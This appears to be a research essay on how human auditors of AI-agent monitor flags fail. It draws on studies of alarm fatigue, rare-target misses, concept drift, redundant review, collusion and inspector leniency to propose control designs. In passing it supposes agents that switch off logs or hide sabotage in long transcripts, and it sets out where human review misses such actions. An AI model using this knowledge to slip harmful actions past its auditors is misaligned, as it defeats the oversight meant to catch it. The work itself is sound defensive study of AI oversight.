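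The Gujarat result is compatible with this, even though better incentives made the same firms more truthful there. Duflo and colleagues present their experiment partly as a test of whether ties to clients can withstand such incentives, but random assignment also weakened the ties themselves, so either change could explain the improvement. A pollution reading also leaves little room for sincere disagreement, whereas judging whether an agent had a good reason to switch off a log requires interpretation, which leaves more room for bias. Bias is therefore probably a bigger problem in AI review than it was in Gujarat, and keeping auditors at a distance from the teams they review probably matters more than paying them for accuracy.

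Time pressure can also narrow what a reviewer notices, even one with no tie to the people under review. In a 2000 experiment by Robert Braun, accountants under greater time pressure recorded the number and size of errors about as well as others did, but paid less attention to signs that someone might have made the errors deliberately. An auditor rushing to clear 300 flags might similarly sort most of them correctly by type but miss that three of them, taken together, suggest an agent is hiding what it did. Braun varied only the time available, and a manager who also makes clear which answer he wants may do more damage than the deadline.

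### Alarms that are usually false

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the "cry-wolf" effect, in which a false alarm makes later warnings less credible. In experiments described in his 1984 book, he warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, then cancelled the shock. They reacted with less fear to the next warning. This is evidence only about fear, and an auditor who feels no fear might still do her job properly.

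James Bliss and colleagues gave volunteers a demanding task while alarms went off, some true and some false. Most people responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a habit called probability matching. This is a poor strategy if they have only the alarm to go on. When 75% of alarms are true, responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

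Matching would be disastrous for an auditor. In the earlier example, nine of 1,009 flags in a week are real. If she properly read only nine flags, chosen at random, she would come across a real one about once every 12 weeks. If a filter first cut the queue to 58 flags, eight of them real, and she read eight at random, she would come across about one real flag a week, even though the filter had lost one. An actual auditor should do better than this, because a good summary would help her choose which flags to read. Still, the example suggests that a filter that loses some real flags can be worth having if the alternative is a queue that nobody takes seriously.

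Reading a flag can be worthwhile even when it is very unlikely to be real. If a careful reading costs $20 and 0.9% of flags are real, reading them all pays for itself when each real flag found prevents more than about $2,200 of harm. But the auditor has to do the tedious reading, and the harm it prevents would fall on the company.

A monitor can also fail by not raising a flag when it should. Psychologists who study automated warnings distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. In some other experiments, misses also made people slightly less willing to act on alarms.

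These studies usually give people other work to do at the same time, as most jobs with alarms do. For example, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had people fly a simulated drone and watch the ground while an automated aid checked the aircraft's systems, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results were consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance.

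The drone pilots could check the instruments themselves and discover that the aid had missed something. An auditor of AI agents seldom can, because people look at so little of what the monitor leaves unflagged. She sees its false alarms every day but rarely sees its misses, so she may come to trust its flags too little and assume too readily that unflagged actions are safe.

### Missing what is rare

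An auditor who opens a flag still has to find the problem in it. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss an object in a cluttered image much more often when the object rarely appears. Later work confirmed the effect many times. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

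Training doesn't stop reviewers from missing more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied specialists who read breast X-rays. According to the researchers' account in Scientific American, *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, they slipped one or two test cases a week into a hospital's normal work over nine months, too few to make cancer noticeably more common. Radiologists in the clinic missed 30% of the cancers in these cases, compared with 12% for other radiologists who read all 100 cases in a single session, where cancer was frequent.

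Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since people who read 100 cases in a special session presumably know that someone is studying them. Either way, an AI company that tests its auditors in a training session where half the cases are staged attacks will probably overestimate how many real attacks they catch. Planted tests give a better estimate when they are rare and arrive in the normal queue.

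Rarer targets are even harder to find. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from players of a mobile game who searched luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Professionals may do better, since a player loses little by missing a bomb. The pattern is still worrying because it depends on how often each *kind* of item appears. If the nine real flags in the example were of nine different kinds, each kind would make up about 0.1% of the queue.

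*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets in later experiments, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one worked, which was inserting short bursts of trials with common targets and immediate feedback. The bursts also produced more false alarms. That could be acceptable in AI review if investigators have time for the extra escalations.

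Monetary rewards improve detection a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when these earned a bigger reward than common ones. But when rarity and reward had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on bonuses for justified escalations, since an auditor may want the bonus and still overlook the flag that would earn it.

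Mind wandering may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for this, the target's rarity added little to their predictions of misses.

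The researchers left open the possibility that rarity has an effect of its own. Their statistical models often fit the data almost equally well, and two decades of earlier work points to other causes as well. They also couldn't control whose mind wandered and when, so boredom or tiredness may have caused both the wandering and some of the misses. If they are broadly right, though, shorter shifts and more varied work might help auditors more than reminders to be suspicious. Finding sabotage in a long transcript is also far harder than finding a T, and may be hard to do at all while distracted.

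### Seeing threats that are not there

Other experiments have found the opposite of the rare-target effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, ranging from harmless to threatening, and asked whether each person was a threat. For half the students, the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call some faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. The other students, who saw a steady mix, did not change their standard.

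Another of their experiments is closer to an auditor's job. They asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. Some proposals were clearly unethical, and some were harmless, such as asking people to list cities they would like to visit. Others were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. When the clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

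This widening of a concept was hard to prevent. In versions with blue and purple dots, it persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them to be consistent. A company shouldn't expect a written definition of a harmful action to keep its auditors' standards fixed.

The effect also works in reverse. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less willing to call a dot blue. Suppose a new agent takes many more shortcuts than the last one, so the company needs strict review more than before. The auditors might instead start to let through borderline actions that they would have escalated a month earlier, because they now see so many worse ones.

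### When each effect should dominate

If real threats are rare, the search experiments predict that an auditor will escalate too little, while the work on widening concepts predicts too much. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction of the error can depend on whether people learn if they were right.

In an online repeat of the dot task, the 51 people whose data were analysed each did the task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People called more of the doubtful dots blue when they had no feedback, but fewer dots blue when they had it. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same, so the standard they applied had changed. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes, gave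 similar results.

Lyu and colleagues suggest an explanation. People who get no feedback may notice that they rarely say "blue" any more, suspect that they have become too strict, and loosen their standard. People who get feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because few blue dots are left to miss, so they become more reluctant to say "blue".

An auditor usually hears about her needless escalations but seldom about the harmful actions she let through, which should push her towards closing more flags. This is an inference from Lyu and colleagues' explanation, since they did not test partial or delayed feedback. It suggests that an AI company should worry more about missed threats than about needless escalations.

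The opposite could happen where auditors never hear what became of their escalations. A team that passes every suspicion to a separate department and gets no reply is in much the same position as Levari's students, and it may escalate increasingly trivial things as serious ones become rarer. Investigating these would take a lot of time, and the investigators might respond by ignoring the team.

Feedback does not explain everything, since participants in the mind-wandering experiment got none and still missed more of the rare targets. The type of task may account for this. People searching for a T among Ls know exactly what they are looking for, and their errors come from overlooking it. The dots and proposals were in plain view but hard to classify. Reviewing a transcript involves both difficulties. An auditor might overlook a clearly harmful command on page 40 of one transcript and escalate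 an ambiguous but harmless one that the summary highlighted. Counting her escalations would not reveal the missed command, and might even make her look vigilant.

Earlier experience also affects whether people widen a concept. In the experiment with shapes, people who started with feedback kept the stricter standard they had just learned after the feedback stopped. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study in which fingerprint examiners who got feedback became more cautious about declaring matches when matches were rare. Without feedback, examiners became neither more cautious nor looser, so professionals may be less prone to widening than students are.

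Lyu and colleagues propose adding a limited number of medical images with known answers to an expert's normal work and giving immediate feedback on them. AI companies could do the same with staged attacks. An auditor would then learn about some of her misses as well as her false alarms, which would correct the lopsided feedback. But the planted cases would add to her workload, and nobody yet knows whether feedback on a few cases is enough to keep her standard steady on the rest.

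### Lucky escapes

Auditors also learn from outcomes, which can mislead them. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this effect in near misses, cases in which only luck prevented harm. In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager who had made poor decisions on an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that it would have failed but for a lucky coincidence. Participants rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

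In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive on or wait when a dust storm was likely. Those who learned that rovers had come through earlier storms undamaged were more likely to drive. Everyone had the same information about the chance of damage, so the earlier escapes gave no reason to take more risk, but they seem to have made the same odds feel less dangerous. The normalization of deviance could begin this way. The space shuttle Challenger was lost after a run of successful launches with a known fault.

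An auditor rarely knows the odds in advance, so she can reasonably lower her estimate of the risk after a harmless outcome. Suppose she thinks that a switched-off log leads to serious harm either 10% or 1% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. Her estimate of the risk is then 5.5%, and five harmless cases should lower it only to about 4.4%. The rover experiment suggests that many people would mistakenly treat the sixth case as routine.

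The fictional manager's ratings are a warning to people who supervise auditors. If an auditor closes a flag that she should have escalated and no harm follows, she and her supervisor will probably both think the decision was sound. The file should record why no harm followed. If the agent did no damage only because it lacked a password, closing the flag was still a mistake, and another agent may have the password.

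## One auditor or two: the arithmetic and the experiments

Most of the people in the experiments above worked alone. An obvious remedy for their lapses is redundant review, in which two or more people judge the same flag. A second auditor adds less if both often fail on the same flag, or if each works less hard than she would have alone.

### How much a second reading adds

Suppose each auditor misses 30% of the harmful actions she reviews. If the auditors' misses are independent, 9% of harmful actions (0.3 × 0.3) get past two auditors, and 2.7% get past three.

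Engineers rarely expect backup parts to do that well, because one cause can disable several of them together. A simple way to allow for such common-cause failures is the beta-factor model. If *q* is the chance that one auditor misses a harmful action, and *β* is the share of her misses whose cause also affects the other auditor, then

P(both miss) = *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

If each auditor misses 30% of cases and a fifth of those misses have a shared cause, both auditors miss 0.2 × 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.3)², or about 12%, of cases. The first term covers misses with a shared cause, and the second covers independent misses that happen to coincide.

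| Share of misses with a shared cause | Missed by two auditors | Missed by three | Missed however many there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 3% | close to 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| 50% | 17% | 15% | 15% |
| 80% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| All | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The last column gives a floor that adding auditors cannot lower. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper about engineered systems, puts the typical share of common-cause failures at a tenth. The share is probably higher for two auditors at one AI company, because they have had the same training and read the same summary and the same explanation from the agent. If the summary leaves out the command that switched off the log, neither auditor will see it.

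Misses can also overlap because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. If auditors miss 10% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, each still misses 30% overall. But two auditors working separately will both miss 1% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. That is slightly worse than if a fifth of misses shared a cause.

Shared causes of misses matter more as individual auditors improve. If two auditors each miss 5% of cases and their misses are unrelated, they both miss the same case 0.25% of the time. If a fifth of each auditor's misses come from shared causes, that rises to about 1.2%, nearly five times as much.

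For the same reason, shared causes account for most joint failures in bribery, where each individual failure is rare. Suppose a briber could win over one auditor in 50. If the two auditors' decisions were unrelated, he could win over both once in 2,500 attempts. If a fifth of the risk is shared, perhaps because the two are friends or have the same grievance, he could win over both about once in 235. The second auditor still removes almost four-fifths of the risk, but a third auditor with the same ties would remove almost none of the remaining risk.

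### Both must approve, or either may

The calculations so far assume that an action goes ahead only if both auditors approve it. Some organisations in effect require only one approval. This happens whenever an engineer who dislikes one auditor's answer can ask another.

The table below applies each rule to the earlier week of 1,009 flags, of which nine are real. Each auditor misses 30% of the real flags and escalates 2% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The second auditor reads only the flags the first approved under "both must approve", and only those the first wanted to escalate under "either may approve".

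| Rule | Real flags approved (of 9) | Harmless flags escalated (of 1,000) | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 2.7 | 20 | 1,009 |
| Both must approve | 0.8 | 40 | about 1,990 |
| Either may approve | 4.6 | fewer than 1 | about 1,035 |

Letting either of two auditors approve an action takes little auditor time and raises few false alarms, but it lets through more harmful actions than a single auditor would. It also nearly doubles a briber's chances, since bribing either auditor is enough.

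The "both must approve" rule catches about two more harmful actions a week but gives investigators twice as many false alarms. At the earlier figure of $20 a reading, the first auditor's work costs about $3,200 for each harmful action she catches. The second auditor's work costs over $10,000 for each additional one she catches, or about $12,000 if a fifth of misses have a shared cause. Double review may therefore be poor value for the whole queue, but it is probably worth the money for the few kinds of flag that could hide a very damaging attack.

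A second auditor also adds delay. If each auditor independently answers within an hour 80% of the time, both do so 64% of the time. An agent that has to wait for approval loses working time. If the agent keeps running during the review, the longer wait adds danger, but the company can avoid most of it by pausing the agent at the first objection.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that more guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons.

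One problem is that an extra component can itself cause the whole system to fail. A plane with more engines is less likely to lose all power, but more likely to be brought down by an engine fire. Likewise, each added guard might be working for an adversary. The worry has some basis, since the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. If one auditor in 50 is corruptible, a team of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one, and a team of 20 has a 33% chance. A corruptible auditor does the most harm where a single auditor can close a case or read secret transcripts alone.

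Sagan's next reason is shirking. When people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, psychologists call it social loafing. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers, but a single crash can't show that fewer would have found it.

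Finally, people who feel safer may take more risks. A company that adds a second auditor might then give its agents wider permissions. If the second auditor cuts the share of harmful actions missed from 30% to 12%, but the agents attempt three times as many, more get through than before.

Norman adds that conscientious staff bypass any safeguard that stops them getting work done, for example by propping open a locked door. Two auditors with a deadline could similarly agree to approve each other's verdicts unread.

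In his published reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepts that guards affect one another's performance and adds to Sagan's list. A site that expands in a hurry may overwork its guards, hold down their pay or skimp on background checks, and interviews suggested that all of this was happening at some American nuclear plants. But he objects that nobody knows how strong these effects are, and that the answer depends heavily on what one assumes.

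Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder versions, in which each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job in each case.

| Guards | No shirking | Each loses 5% per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 15 points per extra guard |
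|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 92% | 87% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| 4 | over 99% | 98% | 92% | 76% |
| 6 | over 99% | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, two guards are better than one. The collapse comes only with more guards, and Bunn considers it implausible because so many sites employ large guard forces. The argument is therefore weaker against adding a second auditor than against adding a fifth or sixth.

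More staff can also help against insiders, because a larger guard force can require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. A single traitor is a serious problem when five guards face three attackers, but hardly matters when there are 20 guards. That advantage comes from outnumbering the attackers in a fight, and it applies to auditors only if a corrupt auditor can't act alone.

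Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security force that keeps hiring whenever people feel unsafe. Security rose at first, then fell because of infiltration by insiders. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse, while overconfidence alone did not cause a reversal. The infiltration result depends on the assumption that the organisation's capacity to supervise its guards stays fixed as their number grows. Ghaffarzadegan notes that the simulated system needed more supervision as well as more hiring, and a company could provide both.

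Good design can also limit the other problems Sagan raises. Auditors who work from different evidence share fewer causes of error, and people shirk less when someone will check their individual work. To guard against overconfidence, managers could set an agent's permissions as if only one auditor were watching.

### Working less hard because someone else is checking

Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, measured shirking in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners believed that only the team's result would count, while others expected feedback on their own performance.

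People working in pairs who expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the two partners did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

A 25% drop in individual performance shouldn't cancel the benefit of a partner. If someone alone finds 70% of failures, two people who each find 52.5% should together find about 77%, provided their misses are unrelated. Unless the people working alone found nearly everything, the result suggests that partners also tended to miss the same failures, though a small real advantage could have gone undetected.

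The loss is smaller when people work one after the other and don't see each other's answers. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search 320 blurred, X-ray-like images for a letter E among Fs. An E appeared in 10% of the images. In one experiment with 60 people, members of a pair could not see each other's marks. People working alone found about 40% of the Es and pairs found about 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if two people searched independently and each found 40%. Pairs also raised about twice as many false alarms.

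In the other experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but that the computer had placed. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session, then stopped appearing although targets remained.

| | People working alone | First inspectors | Second inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 7.6 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Targets found in the last quarter (of 9) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
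| False alarms in the session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent less time than first inspectors, but they found about as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone. The clearest difference was in false alarms, which suggests that people became reluctant to add marks once someone else had checked an image. An auditor who sees that a colleague has closed a flag as harmless might be just as reluctant to reopen it.

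The conclusions are limited because the groups had only about 20 people and partners never really worked together. Cymek combined their results afterwards, so the experiments measured only the effect of participants believing they had a partner. In an earlier chemical-plant simulation that she describes, second checkers who could see a reliable partner's ratings cut their effort substantially. They also had other tasks, as a busy auditor would, which may be why they relied on the partner more.

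The earlier checker may also be a machine. Gizmodo describes another study that Cymek co-wrote, in which people inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects when they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards. Every auditor of AI agents works after a monitor, and often after a filter, so even a single auditor may loaf because they are in effect the second checker.

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology. None found two checkers better than one at detecting errors. Cymek's 2024 experiments did find an advantage, so two checkers can outperform one, but it would be unwise to assume that they will.

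### Dishonesty in pairs

Loafing makes a second auditor less useful, but collusion could make her worse than useless if auditors find it easier to cheat together than alone. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) tested this with a dice game. One person rolls a die in private and reports a number. The partner sees the report, then also rolls in private and reports a number. If the two numbers match, both people earn money, and higher numbers pay more.

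Honest pairs would roll matching numbers one time in six. According to *Collaboration study shows people lie more when colluding* (2015), a news account of the experiment, pairs reported matches about five times that often, and some reported a match on every roll. They lied less when only one partner stood to gain. In AI review, this is a reason to choose a second auditor who gets no bonus when the project ships on time.

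The partners didn't need to discuss anything, because whoever rolled second could produce a match by repeating the number on the screen, much as a second auditor can repeat a colleague's verdict. Dice games differ from auditing in that they have no obvious victim and nobody can prove that a particular report was false.

*Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in 21 kinds of task. Groups were more dishonest when the stakes were higher, when they were in a laboratory rather than the field, and when their lies did not harm others. Leib adds in Scientific American that dishonesty spreads between partners, and recommends acting on early signs of it and forgiving people who report their own part. Averages over such varied tasks may be misleading. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argued that even the coin-flip studies in an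 earlier review of lying experiments differed too much to combine.

These games test whether people lie together. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested whether a second official makes bribery harder. A briber could offer up to 12 units of money, which tripled when transferred. An official who accepted could then choose whether to provide a corrupt service, which earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The same people played together for ten rounds.

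In some versions, two officials decided jointly. They first chose separately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice won, so either official could veto a corrupt one. If each official is corrupt half the time and they decide independently, both should be corrupt only a quarter of the time.

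Corruption rose instead. The messages indicate that arguments about profit displaced arguments about the public, and Schikora concludes that pairs were better at building a profitable relationship with the briber. The officials faced no risk of exposure, so the experiment doesn't test one of the main reasons for having a second person, which is that they might report the first. It also gave officials who disagreed time to persuade each other, and a company that tells two auditors to "discuss and agree" is using the same procedure.

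In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), the second person was instead on the briber's side, and both people had to agree to offer the bribe. This made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The nearest equivalent in AI review is to require two engineers to sign the explanation of what their agent did. This might discourage some improper approaches to auditors, but the experiment is little evidence of whether two auditors would resist such an approach.

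### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have far more experience of second checks than AI companies do. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, especially if a mistake could be dangerous. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. Across all the studies, nurses made the required check for 52% to 97% of doses.

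Most studies did not record whether the second check was independent. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing her colleague's answer. In a primed check, she hears something like "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" and only has to agree.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) describes a study in which observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses.

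| Kind of check, where the rules required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Where double checks were compulsory, they had no clear association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where checks were optional, nurses made one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower with one. Nurses who choose to ask for a check may be more careful in general, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

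This is strong evidence that a compulsory second check can become a formality, but the 36 independent checks are too few to show whether independent checks fail. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices similarly argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that a shortage of good studies is no reason to abandon independent checks, as long as hospitals use them selectively.

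A second nurse can check the right item but miss the mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses made 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

Even when double-checking helps, the benefit may be small. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines under double-checking and 2.98 under single-checking, or about one error avoided per 1,160 checks. At the 6.4 minutes per check that Westbrook and colleagues measured, avoiding one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This is only a rough guide because the error rates and the checking time come from different hospitals, but it shows why a company might reserve second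 reviews for its most dangerous flags.

Nurses seem to do this informally. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that their reasons for skipping a check include interruptions, heavy workloads, having no colleague free and believing the risk is low. It recommends that hospitals require double-checks only in higher-risk situations and provide the staff to do them.

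### When a second auditor adds protection

Hiding the first verdict from the second auditor is the easiest improvement, and the hospital evidence suggests that it won't happen unless the system enforces it. Nurses stand beside each other and talk, but software can send a flag to a second auditor without showing the first auditor's decision or notes, or whether anyone has already reviewed the flag. That would prevent the reluctance to disagree that Cymek's second inspectors showed and give a colluding auditor no verdict to copy.

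Two auditors share fewer errors when they see different information. One could read the summary and the agent's explanation, while the other reads only the raw transcript. If this cut the shared part of their misses from a half to a fifth, joint misses would fall from 17% to 12%. Adding a third auditor who reads the same summary would only reduce them to 15%.

Using an auditor from a different employer helps most against undue pressure. If one manager wants the queue empty by Thursday, two auditors who report to that manager may both give way. An outsider will probably know less about the company's systems and so miss more. But if she misses 40% of harmful actions, the company's own auditor misses 30%, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action 12% of the time. That is the same rate as for two company auditors who each miss 30%, with a fifth of those misses due to shared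 causes. None of these experiments varied the employer, so the case for using a different one rests on reasoning about shared causes. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also worked for separate firms, but they were not independent while the factories chose and paid them.

The two auditors should also be unable to find each other, because Schikora's officials became more corrupt when they could negotiate. Random assignment gives more protection with two auditors than with one. If software draws two from a team of 20, a briber who wants at least an even chance of controlling both has to corrupt 15 of them, compared with ten if each flag goes to one auditor.

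Individual accountability is the condition with the most direct experimental support. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, expecting personal feedback restored the benefit of working in pairs. That feedback should be based on cases with known answers, because scoring auditors on how often they agree would reward guessing what a colleague will say, as in the dice game.

When two auditors judge the same flags blind, the company can also estimate how many harmful actions they both miss. Suppose that over a year one auditor escalates 60 actions that turn out to be harmful, the other escalates 50, and 40 are on both lists. The first auditor caught 40 of the second's 50, or 80%. If she caught 80% of all harmful actions, there were 75 in total, and the two auditors together found 70 and missed five. The real number missed is probably higher, because an action that deceives both auditors for the same reason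 appears on neither list.

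## Records and surveys of working inspectors and alert handlers

Most people in the experiments knew they were being studied, and few had a job at stake. Records of ordinary work avoid both problems. They can also cover thousands or millions of decisions, enough to detect effects too small for most experiments. However, nobody assigned the working conditions at random, and usually nobody knows which decisions were right.

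### Garages that compete for customers

In New York State, private garages test cars' emission controls. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by being lenient. Drivers who fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage that loses a driver also loses years of repair work.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They compared pass rates by the number of competitors each garage had within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. Each extra competitor was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars fail, this means roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passes instead. The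 first competitor seems to matter about three times as much.

Crowded districts differ from quiet ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at cases in which competition shouldn't matter. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates were lower where there were more neighbouring garages, which suggests that location has some effect that competition doesn't explain. Competition made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

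The best evidence of cheating comes from a rule that was stricter for newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. The state allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to have two indicators unset, but newer cars only one, which makes the trick harder. Each extra competitor was associated with a rise of about 0.25 percentage points in the pass rate of the older cars, and almost no rise for the newer ones. The slightly stricter rule therefore seems to have removed most of the opportunity for leniency. An AI company could similarly forbid auditors to close a flag about a disabled log based only on the agent's explanation.

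Bribes to individual inspectors seem to explain little of the leniency. Inspectors earn mostly hourly wages, undercover operations have found few bribes, and Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage. The leniency comes from the employer, which is closer to undue pressure than to the economists' model of an inspector weighing a bribe. Screening auditors for dishonesty would therefore do little to reduce it.

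CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research which found that competition deters misconduct. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but only if they faced competitive pressure. This finding and the New York result are compatible if competition punishes misconduct that customers dislike and rewards misconduct they want. A driver with a faulty car wants a lenient test, and an engineer with a deadline may want a lenient auditor. The New York result is therefore most relevant to AI companies that let engineers choose who reviews their agents, or that hire outside reviewers who hope to be hired again.

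### Who pays the inspector, and who has been before

Many large brands pay for inspections of their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as locked fire exits and child labour. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these inspections at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large firm carried out all of them, and its inspectors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per visit.

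| Feature of the inspection | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | about 2% more |

Teams with longer-serving members also recorded more violations, but each additional year of service added fewer than the one before. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no clear difference. More surprisingly, arriving unannounced made no clear difference either, even though factories had several weeks to prepare for announced visits.

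The firm didn't assign inspectors to factories at random, which could distort such comparisons. If it sent its least experienced people to its cleanest factories, inexperienced inspectors would seem lenient. The firm told Short and colleagues that it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. They also allowed for the tendency of violations to fall with each inspection. Nobody rechecked the factories, so a lower count doesn't prove that inspectors missed violations.

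The effect of who pays looks small compared with the result of the Gujarat experiment, where false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. This may be because the two studies measured different things and the Gujarat reform changed much more than who paid. It may also be because the brand nearly always decided who would pay for the factory inspections, so a supplier might have had to pay without being free to choose a lenient inspector. If so, preventing engineers from choosing their auditor may matter more than whose budget her salary comes from.

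The lower counts from returning inspectors fit the experiments on sincere bias, in which people judged more favourably when they had a tie to one side. The counts may also be lower because a returning inspector looks mainly for the problems she found last time. An AI company would have trouble distinguishing these two causes from the records alone, but in either case it could assign someone new to the project.

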